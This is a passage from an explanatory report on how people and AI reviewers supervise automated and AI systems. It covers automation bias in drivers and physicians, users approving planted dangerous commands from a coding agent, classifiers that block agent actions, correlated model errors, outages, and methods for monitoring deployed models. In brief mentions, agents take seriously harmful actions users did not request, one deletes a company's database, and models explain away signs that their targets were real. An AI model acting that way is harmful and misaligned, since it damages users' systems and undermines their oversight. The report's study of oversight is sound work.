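Other safeguards might have made up for the operator's inattention, but Uber had removed or neglected them. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. In these simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 cases and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

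Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put a second person in each car. It then gave both jobs to one operator, partly to run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the cabin videos, although those they checked between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the phone rules. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

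### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The Tempe operator wasn't looking, but people also miss errors in output they are actively using. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each diagnosed six fictional patients. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and they could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half, chosen at random, got suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the group with error-free suggestions and 73.3% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

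The averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups scored the same on those cases, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. Automation bias may not explain all of that gap, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. The gap therefore includes both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. A third group working without AI would have shown how much each contributed.

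*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the participants' baseline in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more to output that is harder to check.

Experienced supervisors miss fewer faults, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists'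 accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real products may be wrong less often, but if supervisors grow more complacent as errors become rarer, each error could be harder to catch.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than radiologists rate mammograms. By default, Claude Code used to ask before each action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

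Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more requests they rejected only about 5%. These two figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, but they fit what Bainbridge wrote about attention.

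The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the study to promote a product that replaces permission requests. But many of its customers had already stopped reviewing each action. By the company's figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests.

Frequent requests for confirmation can lead operators to approve out of habit. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. It often halted with an unclear error message, and operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed because the messages rarely meant anything. In one case an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The machine's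 software faults led to six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. Dickerson concludes that giving a person no task except approving a machine's actions is a design failure rather than a safeguard.

Experienced users of coding agents tend to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

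This may be a sensible way to divide one's attention, but the figures don't measure how many errors it catches. According to The Decoder, users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Many of the other reasons had nothing to do with errors, such as users wanting to take the next step themselves. Interrupting also can't stop an action that takes seconds, like the deletion of PocketOS's database.

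People supervise AI agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has thousands of steps.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

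Anthropic's replacement for most approval requests is a *classifier*, a model that examines each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. It became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic ran it on the same dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The published totals are enough to work out how often people and the classifier missed the same ones:

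| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the total to 943. The testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it let through. They therefore did worse on the commands the classifier missed, where a second reviewer was needed, perhaps because these looked less dangerous.

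The 89% figure means little without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not publish for this test, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, but Anthropic does not report how many of those actions were harmless. The classifier also did better than manual approval in Anthropic's study of real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

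A second AI model adds the most protection when it makes different mistakes from the first. But models often make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text from the internet, with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of older models. A misconception common in the text can end up in all of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

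Suppose the refund assistant gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. The shop has a second model decide the same claims independently, and an employee checks every disagreement. The second model also gets 10% of claims wrong. If its errors were unrelated to the assistant's, it would be wrong on about 10 of the 100 claims the assistant got wrong. At the measured rate of 60%, both models would give the same wrong answer on about 6 of those 10, and the employee wouldn't check them. But if both models tend to get the same kinds of claim wrong, the second might be wrong on 50 of the 100, and 30 errors would go through. The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so the shop would also need to measure how often that happens.

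Using different models can still help. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini tended to leave out a red piece while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one, so comparing their answers would have exposed many of these slips. If both models run on the same faulty serving stack, though, the fault may corrupt the check as well as the work.

### The bug that Opus 4.7 found

A reviewer, human or AI, also needs enough ability and information to recognise a fault. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, which kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning, passed both human and automated code review. After finding the cause, Anthropic ran its automated review tool on the original code changes again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the code repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

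The repositories probably mattered because the bug arose from the interaction between how Claude Code handled the conversation, the API, and the feature that lets the model reason at length. Each part could look fine to a reviewer who saw only that part. Anthropic responded by giving its review tool access to more repositories.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single bug that Anthropic already knew about. The company did not report how many times it ran each model, how many false alarms each raised, or whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra code. It also did not release Opus 4.7 until three weeks after the faulty change went out. The test does show that two models from the same developer don't always miss the same faults, and that a stronger model can catch one that an earlier model overlooked.

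### When supervision reduces errors

Supervision works better when reviewers are shown where to look. In a second trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, which was averaged from three models of different families and shown with a traffic light. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which of them helped. But it suggests that people and AI reviewers can do better in combination if the AI directs people's attention to the doubtful cases.

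Explanations are a less certain remedy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, found that physicians were better at spotting and correcting a model's errors when the model explained its reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. An explanation probably helps most when the reader can check it against something else, such as the scan itself.

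People also seem to engage more with a few important decisions than with a stream of small ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach rather than because they caught an error, but the 39% rate makes it unlikely that most people approve plans without reading them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

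Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary work than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients. When the researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had the chatbot's help, they did little better than chance, so the physicians apparently weren't copying its assessments wholesale. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

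A human reviewer can even make results worse. According to an essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. The reviewer may overrule correct decisions more often than wrong ones. This argument applies only where the AI's advantage is consistent, and an operational fault can suddenly remove that advantage. The shop might therefore do better if its employee left routine refunds to the AI and stepped in when refunds changed abruptly.

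To be useful then, the employee needs time and practice. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and limited the speed to 25 mph, which gave everyone longer to react. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or train on a simulator. She warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. For failures that develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the plant.

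## Are AI execution errors harder to correct than human ones?

To correct an error, someone has to notice it, find its cause, contain the harm, repair what went wrong and stop it from happening again. An AI system can be harder to correct than a person at one of these stages and easier at another.

Suppose the shop can use either 20 clerks, who each decide 10 refund claims an hour, or one AI assistant that decides all 200 claims an hour. Both follow the same refund policy, and both sometimes get a claim wrong. The clerks in this comparison should be realistic too, because people often compare AI systems with a careful professional who seldom makes mistakes and readily admits them.

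### Noticing

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes audits in which several professionals independently judge the same case. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, equivalent to one premium of $9,500 and another of $16,700. In another study the book describes, 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three and a half years on average.

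The insurance company had not known about the problem. Normally only one underwriter handles a case, so nobody sees what a colleague would have charged.

People also leave many errors unreported. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm that older patients on the Medicare programme suffered during their care. Staff did not think of most of the rest as something to report. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan similarly argues in Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* that whenever an algorithm turns out to be biased, people should worry about the algorithm but even more about how humans currently make such decisions.

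Auditing the assistant is much easier than auditing the clerks. The shop can give it the same claim 20 times, or give 1,000 old claims to both this week's version and last week's, without taking anyone away from their work. Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring discrimination may be easier to detect if every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm, because the outcome depends directly on one ranking. With different algorithms, the outcome depends on how all the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

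On the other hand, a manager can compare 20 clerks with one another. If one clerk misreads the policy and refuses twice as many claims as the other 19, a manager who looks at the figures will see it. A fault that affects all the assistant's decisions makes them wrong in the same way, so none stands out. The shop then has to compare them with its own past results or with a different system's decisions.

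AI errors are therefore harder to notice only when nobody makes such comparisons. People often don't make them, as the silent faults at Anthropic showed, but human errors go unnoticed for the same reason.

### Diagnosing

*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019, reprinted in the Deccan Herald) compares two studies of racial bias that Mullainathan worked on, in which the search for a cause went very differently. For the earlier study, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers thousands of invented résumés that were alike except for the names. Applicants with names common among white Americans got about 50% more replies than those with names common among Black Americans. But Mullainathan says that finding bias on average did not show that any particular firm was at fault.

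The other study, led by Ziad Obermeyer and published in *Science* in 2019, examined a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers had the program's scores and medical records for nearly 50,000 patients. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers traced the gap to the decision to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

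This was a design failure, because the program predicted costs as its developers intended. An operational fault in a program like this should be easier to trace, since engineers can compare the faulty system with one that works. If the shop keeps good records, it can run the $4,000 claim again with the limit set to $100 and see whether the assistant still pays. Nobody can rerun a clerk's decision with one detail changed. She can say what she was thinking, which is often useful, but she may not remember or know.

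Replaying a failed request has limits too. A served model can give different answers to the same prompt, and privacy rules may keep the original request from the engineers. When the cause lies in the model's weights, reproducing the error doesn't explain it. Santoro compares this with nuclear deterrence, which fails if nobody can tell who launched an attack. Similarly, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an outcome when nobody can reconstruct how the system reached it.

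Human minds are also hard to read, but people can reason from their own. A manager can guess that a clerk was tired or confused two similar forms. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes a case where such guesses would fail. Image-recognition networks were usually about as accurate as people, but they identified pictures resembling static or wavy lines as animals and objects with over 99.6% confidence.

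Even when the fault is in ordinary software, its symptoms can mislead engineers. OpenAI (2026) reported that on June 2, 2026, its coding agent Codex wrongly rejected requests with code 429, which normally means that a user has sent too many. A customer who responded by sending fewer requests would not have fixed the problem.

Such confusion is much older than AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow opened *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control panel light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak.

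Perrow blamed *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. The serving stack of a large AI company fits this description well, and so does a nuclear plant run entirely by people. AI errors are often easier to diagnose than human ones when the fault is in the software around the model and someone has kept records, but they can be harder to diagnose when the cause is inside the weights.

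### Containing

Scharre's report offers a way to compare systems by their *damage potential*, which is the damage a system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system works and how long the correction takes. Scharre adds up the damage potential of all identical systems in use, because a software flaw in one is probably in the others too. In one of the report's examples, eight F-22 fighter jets lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line.

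Suppose a misreading of the shop's policy leads to a wrong decision on one claim in ten, and nobody notices for eight hours. The error would affect 8 customers if a single clerk made it and 160 if the assistant did.

The comparison changes if the error is in the instructions. If the manager gives all 20 clerks a memo with the wrong limit, the clerks can also get 160 claims wrong. Santoro argues that a flawed input may produce one flawed outcome in a manual decision but many in an algorithmic one. This is true of a single decision, but a wrong entry in a shared database can mislead everyone who consults it.

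The shop might hope that one of the clerks reads the memo, finds it absurd and asks about it. Scharre argued that autonomous systems lack this ability because they can't step outside their instructions and use common sense. People have it but don't always use it. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a caller posing as a doctor told nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the box of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to give it when the researchers stopped them. In a 1977 study with a familiar drug, where nurses could talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 went along with an overdose. People seem to catch a senseless order when they know the subject and have someone to ask.

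Current language models can also question an odd instruction, so Scharre's argument applies less to them than to the software of 2016. But models never get to assess many operational faults, such as the mistyped refund limit. When they do assess a problem, they can still misjudge it, as when Claude models explained away signs that their targets were real companies.

How soon a person can step in depends on how the system works. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements:

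- A *semi-autonomous* system stops after each task and waits for approval.
- A *supervised* system keeps going unless a person halts it.
- A *fully autonomous* system runs where nobody can watch it and intervene in time.

A supervised system can be nearly as risky as a fully autonomous one. Scharre says that giving an inattentive person the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control". A person can also fail after taking over. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to take control. They recognised the problem within 11 seconds but misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Loss of practice makes such failures more likely, and a shop that has dismissed its clerks has nobody to take over.

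Perrow's other main concept, *tight coupling*, describes systems in which one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have no time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department can wait until next week. Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, will eventually have accidents that no single failure explains. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built. He also warned that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

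An incident on July 23, 2026, fits Perrow's warning. According to OpenAI (2026), a supplier's maintenance system went further than intended during routine work and removed network routes into and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers began shifting traffic elsewhere about an hour later, and by late morning service had begun to recover. Then the supplier's automatic defence against *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a network with traffic to make it unusable, switched on in other regions and discarded OpenAI's traffic. The defence was a working safety device, but it caused a second outage. Engineers had to get it lifted, and the incident lasted almost seven hours. OpenAI did not say what set off the defence.

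Once someone knows about a fault, the company that runs an AI model can withdraw it everywhere within minutes or hours. This is one advantage AI systems have at this stage, since no authority can correct a mistaken belief among 20,000 doctors that quickly. But withdrawal helps little if the damage takes nine seconds, as it did at PocketOS, and it helps only if something else can do the work in the meantime. On the whole, the claim that AI errors are harder to correct is most convincing at this stage.

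### When many institutions rely on one system

*Algorithmic monoculture* is when many institutions make decisions with the same algorithm, much as farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made the idea precise in 2021, in work that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution and still leave society worse off than several less accurate judges would, because those judges make their mistakes independently.

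A shared system does not necessarily cause more errors on average. Suppose 100 shops each run their own refund software, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, one shop a year has a fault. If all 100 use the same software, and it has the same 1% chance, the average is still one shop a year. But in most years no shop has a fault, and about once a century all 100 have one together. A shared supplier might also afford better engineers and bring the 1% down.

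The rare bad year can still be worse than 100 separate faults, because customers can't turn to another shop and the shops can't borrow each other's staff. Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated this kind of harm in hiring, where the fear is that an applicant whom the shared algorithm rejects at one firm will be rejected everywhere. But if each firm hires its favourite among the applicants who are left, the runner-up at one firm may get the job at the next. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, although they may be different people.

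This reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and refunds and diagnoses have no such limit. When a shared fault causes a valid refund claim to be refused, no other customer receives the money instead, and a missed case of sepsis in one hospital does not lead to a correct diagnosis in another.

Institutions can reduce the risk by choosing different models, though by less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants whom a language model ranked highest for the same job. If every firm uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose applicants independently and at random, the share would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each of the 20 firms picked a model at random from a varied set, the share was around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of those rejections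 were errors. But the models evidently agreed much more than independent judges would.

Companies that use different models may also depend on the same machines. On September 3, 2026, three major services failed at about the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down together. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*:

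| Service | Disruption | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About three and a half hours for some services, resolved at 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., then further errors; resolved by 9:15 a.m. | A routing error in the first period |

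There is some reason to suspect a link between the first two. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as its users (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Earlier in the year, Anthropic had announced an agreement to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. But SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not say which infrastructure had failed.

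The link to OpenAI is much weaker. Some people on social media guessed that users of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's problem began 80 minutes after Claude's, but the company blamed a routing error. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no outages in their cloud services that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally. As of September 4, Xinhua had found no public confirmation of a common cause.

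A rough calculation shows why people looked for a shared cause. If each service were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. On September 3 the outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes. But independence is doubtful even without a shared cause, because all three companies are busy, and probably changing their software, on weekday mornings.

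Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, advised businesses in ITPro to use more than one model and to have a plan for working without any. The second step may matter more, because a business that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have lost both that morning, and it could hardly have known in advance whether the two shared a data centre.

### Repairing

Mullainathan's main argument is that bias is easier to correct in software than in people, because software can be updated while people's brains have proved much less pliable. He wrote that training against unconscious bias has a modest effect at best. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer of the hospital program tried predicting a combination of illness and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the bias they had measured by 84%. The researchers then offered other health systems free help building an unbiased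 version, and many accepted.

The comparison is between one program and a whole population of employers. If a single clerk has misread the policy, her manager can correct her in a minute, faster than most companies can release new software. Software is easier to correct when the same error has to be fixed in thousands of places.

An operational fault can be even easier to repair than the bias in the hospital program, because engineers may only need to undo a change. In one incident, a new routing setting sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity. OpenAI restored the old routing, and the disruption ended after about 40 minutes.

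But a repair does not always reach every copy. Anthropic deployed its fix for the 2025 routing error on September 4, but the fix did not reach all of the company's own platforms until September 16. Many organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after a better one came out. People who run downloaded model weights privately may never install the corrected version. Fixing a fault in the weights may require new training, which can cost far more than retraining a clerk.

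Repairing the system also doesn't correct its past decisions. With good records, the shop can search for every claim above $100 that the assistant approved alone while the wrong limit was in force, and have staff check each one. If a clerk had misread the policy for a month, the shop might have to reopen all her files. Even a quick fix can leave small disruptions. After OpenAI resolved its errors of September 3, some people who controlled Codex remotely had to pair their phones with it again.

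AI errors are easier to repair than human ones when one company controls all the copies and the fault is in the software or settings, but harder when the fault is in the weights or the copies belong to many owners.

### Preventing recurrence

Aviation shows how much people can learn from errors when they can report them safely. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

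In 1976, the US aviation authority therefore set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for it. Pilots, controllers and others report errors and near misses in confidence, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes the names and publishes warnings. The system has received more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer since, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from the reports.

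Near-miss reporting depends on people who realise they nearly caused an accident and can explain how. An AI system with a silent fault typically produces no such report, and a deployed model doesn't usually learn from its mistakes during use.

However, preventing an exact repeat of a known fault is probably easier with AI than with people, because a developer can turn each known failure into an automatic test that every later version has to pass. Before each update, the shop could test that the assistant still refers a $4,000 claim to staff. Such a test lasts as long as someone maintains it, whereas clerks forget lessons and leave for other jobs.

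New faults are harder to eliminate. Scharre's report cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers to check it. Faults can also stay hidden until another system fails. In October 2025, a supplier's error exposed an unexpected problem in Anthropic's own infrastructure that both interrupted the service and slowed the recovery, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*.

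Perrow would have expected this, and he doubted that more safeguards could prevent it. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers and other dangerous workplaces with few serious accidents, and credited this record to constant training, backup arrangements and the freedom of even junior crew members to halt operations. The two views conflict less than they seem to. If a system has a 1% chance of a major accident each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. At 0.01% a year, it is 1%. Both systems will fail eventually, but a developer who lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.01% prevents most of the harm that people alive today would otherwise see.

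### For which kinds of system does the claim hold?

The claim that AI execution errors are harder to correct than human ones holds best for systems that act quickly, can't undo their actions and run in many identical copies, such as weapons, vehicles, and agents with full access to live data. A fault in these systems can do most of its damage before anyone notices it, so it matters little how easy the fault is to fix afterward. The claim also holds when the fault lies in a model's weights and nobody can find or remove its cause.

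AI execution errors are mostly no harder to correct than human ones when the system's decisions can be delayed and reversed and its operators keep good records. For example, if a refund assistant's payments go out after a day's delay, its errors may well be easier to correct than those of 20 clerks, as long as somebody examines the records and a few people can still decide claims by hand.

| Stage | Human decision-making | AI decision-making | Are AI errors harder to correct? |
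|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Professionals disagree widely without knowing it, and much harm goes unreported | Retesting is cheap, but identical copies make identical errors | Only if nobody compares the system with past results or another system |
| Diagnosing | People can explain themselves, not always correctly, and nobody can rerun their decisions | Logs and replays can expose software faults, but causes in the weights may stay unknown | Often no for the surrounding software; often yes for the weights |
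| Containing | Individual errors spread slowly, and a colleague may object | A fault can affect every copy at once, and faster than anyone can react | Yes, especially for fast and irreversible actions |
| Repairing | One person may need a minute, a whole profession many years | One change can correct every copy that a company controls | Usually no, except for faults in the weights or in copies that others control |
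| Preventing recurrence | Confidential reports spread lessons, but people forget or leave | Tests guard against known faults, but changes bring new ones | No for a known fault; uncertain for new ones |

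## How can a developer monitor a deployed model for faults?

To find a silent fault, a developer has to compare the system with something, such as another server, an earlier version or its own past results. Comparisons made before a release protect the most users, but some faults appear only under real traffic.

### Listing the faults to look for

Engineers in older industries often start with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). A team lists the ways a system could fail, and for each one writes down likely causes, warning signs and safeguards. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI. They sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Their table has 12 failure modes. One of these, "unsafe actions", is filled in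 here for the refund agent:

| | Survey's entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Unsafe actions | Pays the wrong customer |
| Level | Agent's loop and conduct | Agent's loop and conduct |
| Causes | Unclear procedures, excess permissions, mistaken target, no rollback | Misread order number; a payment account that can pay anyone |
| Warning signs | Action outside the task, access to credentials, attempted destructive step | Payee's name differs from the name on the claim |
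| Safeguards | Minimal permissions, independent check, confirmation, rollback | Payment software rejects mismatched names; money leaves after a day's delay |

A team can rank the rows by multiplying the probability of each failure by its average cost. If the agent pays the wrong customer once in 1,000 claims and loses $80 each time, the risk is 8 cents per claim. A false payment of $4,000 once in 100,000 claims adds only 4 cents. But Pan and colleagues warn that a few agent failures can be catastrophic while most are harmless, so a team should also look at the worst case in each row.

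FMEA mainly takes staff time, and the team has to revisit the table whenever the model, prompt or tools change. It can't cover a failure that nobody on the team imagines. Anthropic's top-k bug, for example, reached users in 2025 after the company fixed a different bug and removed a patch that had been hiding the top-k one. Few people would have listed that sequence in advance. Pan and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet measured how much such controls improve reliability in the field.

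### Before everyone receives a change

A developer that serves a model on several kinds of chip can send the same prompts to each and compare the results, but it should not expect identical answers. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 25,282 test questions. They then reran it, switched to another serving program, used one GPU instead of eight, and tried an older type of GPU. None of these changes should affect quality, yet each changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, so an alarm that required identical results would have gone off every time.

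Their test, which checks whether more marks worsened than improved, flagged none of the four. It did flag a compressed version of a larger model, whose score had dropped from 57% to 18%. The compressed weights did much better in a different serving program, which suggests the first program had a bug.

The main drawback is computing time, which a developer can reduce by leaving out questions that never distinguish between versions. In one set of 12,032 questions, the model's mark on 5,604 stayed the same in all ten runs with some randomness added. Removing those questions cut the set almost in half but kept at least 85% of the questions whose marks changed in two real comparisons.

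This kind of comparison could have exposed the configuration that made Claude insert Thai words on one type of chip. It would have caught the top-k bug only if the test had reproduced the batch sizes that triggered it, and would have missed the routing error if the test prompts had bypassed the load balancer.

A canary release can catch faults that appear only with real traffic. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5% to 10% of traffic and watching delays, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. That may be too short for a rare fault. If a fault spoils one request in 10,000 and the canary handles 5,000 requests, there is about a 61% chance that it produces no bad answers, and somebody still has to recognise any that it does produce.

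Canaries also delay good changes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that retrains a prediction model when its data change and puts every new version through a two-stage canary. The study used 13 data streams and scored each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When each retraining lowered the score by no more than one wrong prediction did, removing the canary improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, presumably because most new versions were better than the old ones. The score counts all wrong predictions equally, so the result is weak evidence about canaries meant to prevent one disastrous release.

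Other teams run automatic tests before each release and block versions that fail. In an example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a prompt update removed a reminder about a policy, and the measure of policy violations rose from 0.00 to 0.12 in the release test. The developers restored the old prompt. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed more than 20 internal releases over four weeks, and no version that passed the tests later needed a rollback. This is weak evidence that the tests work, because the study had no comparison group of untested releases.

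To find which instruction in a prompt causes a problem, a developer can remove one line at a time and repeat the tests, a method called *ablation*. Anthropic found the harmful length limit in Claude Code this way. A prompt with 40 lines needs 40 extra test runs. Ablation can still miss lines that overlap. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing only one may change nothing. Testing the removal of every pair of lines would take 780 runs.

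### Tests on the live system

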